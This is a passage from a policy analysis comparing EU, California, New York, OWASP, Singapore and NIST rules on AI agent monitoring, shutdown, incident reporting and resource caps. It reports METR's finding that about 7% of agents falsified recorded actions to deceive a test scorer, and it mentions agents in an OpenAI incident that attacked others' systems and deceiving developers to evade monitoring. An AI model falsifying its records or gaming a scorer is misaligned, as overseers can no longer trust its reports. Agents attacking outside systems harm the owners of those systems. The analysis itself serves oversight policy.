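Most of these changes concern permissions, monitoring and shutdown. The closest thing to a resource limit in the August plan is "volumetric detection", a check for unusual amounts of traffic on approved connections. OpenAI does not describe it as a hard cap. The plan sets no limit on how many agents may run at once or on what they may do together.

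### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Design the system to record events automatically | Provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer |
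| Design the system so that a person can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | Provider |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation | Deployer |
| Suspend use and inform the provider and authorities if the system may present a serious risk | Deployer |
| Tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, then the authorities | Deployer |
| Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Provider |

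The reporting deadline shortens to ten days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may meet the deadline with an incomplete first report, which addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Medicare case.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The reporting duty is in another chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before those dates.

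Even then, the rules would probably not cover incidents like OpenAI's. The Act does not treat an agent that takes a hacking test or looks up medical spending as high-risk merely because it can do damage, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. Six months of logs may also be too short. A company that reviewed its agents' activity in October 2026 would have had logs going back only to April, so it could not have checked what they did in November 2025.

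Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU rules may cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the July attack, because that model was already on the market. It is less clear whether they cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

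### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models they haven't released to the public.

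The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but neither OpenAI incident did. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of their recorded actions, but these were small experiments aimed at deceiving the test's automatic scorer, so it is debatable whether they meet the definition.

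New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, so the law did not apply to either OpenAI incident.

OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case would have exceeded all these deadlines if the laws had applied. But these laws mainly require reports to public authorities, and a report to California would not in itself have warned an agency in Canberra. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. To help victims repair their systems, such a law would need a duty to notify them directly.

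### Duties without a cap

The EU AI Act and the two state laws require people to keep records, monitor, intervene or report. They do not require a cap on an agent's computing power, messages, traffic or spending, or on the number of agents. The EU's rules for automated trading require limits as well.

One reason for the difference is that traders have obvious quantities to limit, such as the value of an order, while AI systems do too many kinds of work for one number to suit them all. But a law could require each operator to set and explain its own limits, including an aggregate limit for agents that run together. Regulators would still face the problem they have in trading, where some firms set limits so high that they have little effect.

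The July attack supports such a requirement, because people saw warnings and let the agents continue. An automatic limit works even if nobody makes the right decision at the time. The Medicare case supports the existing emphasis on monitoring and reporting, because no reasonable cap would have prevented it. But nobody can enforce these duties in advance, as with obligations in KAoS.

### Guidance from OWASP, Singapore and NIST

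Of the three, technical guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, recommends caps most clearly, but following it is voluntary. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* has an entry on "Unbounded Consumption" that recommends limits on input size, rate limits and quotas for each user, timeouts, restrictions on the number of queued and total actions, and monitoring for unusual use.

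OWASP mostly addresses users who overload a service, run up its owner's bill or copy its model through repeated questions, rather than agents that attack somebody else's computers. Also, if one operator runs thousands of agents, together they can use far more than a per-user quota allows, unless they all count as the same user.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also voluntary, advises organizations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, mainly by restricting its tools, permissions and environment. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval, monitor the agent in use, and be able to take it offline if it malfunctions. A resource limit would fit this approach, but the framework does not set one or make it a condition of using an agent.

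The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use. Control SC-5 requires an organization to choose types of denial-of-service events and either protect against them or limit their effects. An optional addition restricts people's ability to launch such attacks on other systems. This would be useful for an operator whose agents might overload somebody else's server.

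Control SC-6 deals with resource limits more directly. It calls for an organization to protect the availability of chosen resources by allocating them according to priority, by quota, or in another way. An organization can satisfy SC-6 with priorities alone, without the cap that a quota sets, even though priorities gave other programs little protection in the Fence test.

NIST includes SC-5 in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but leaves SC-6 out of all three. A federal agency could therefore adopt the full set for its most critical systems without giving any of its agents a quota.
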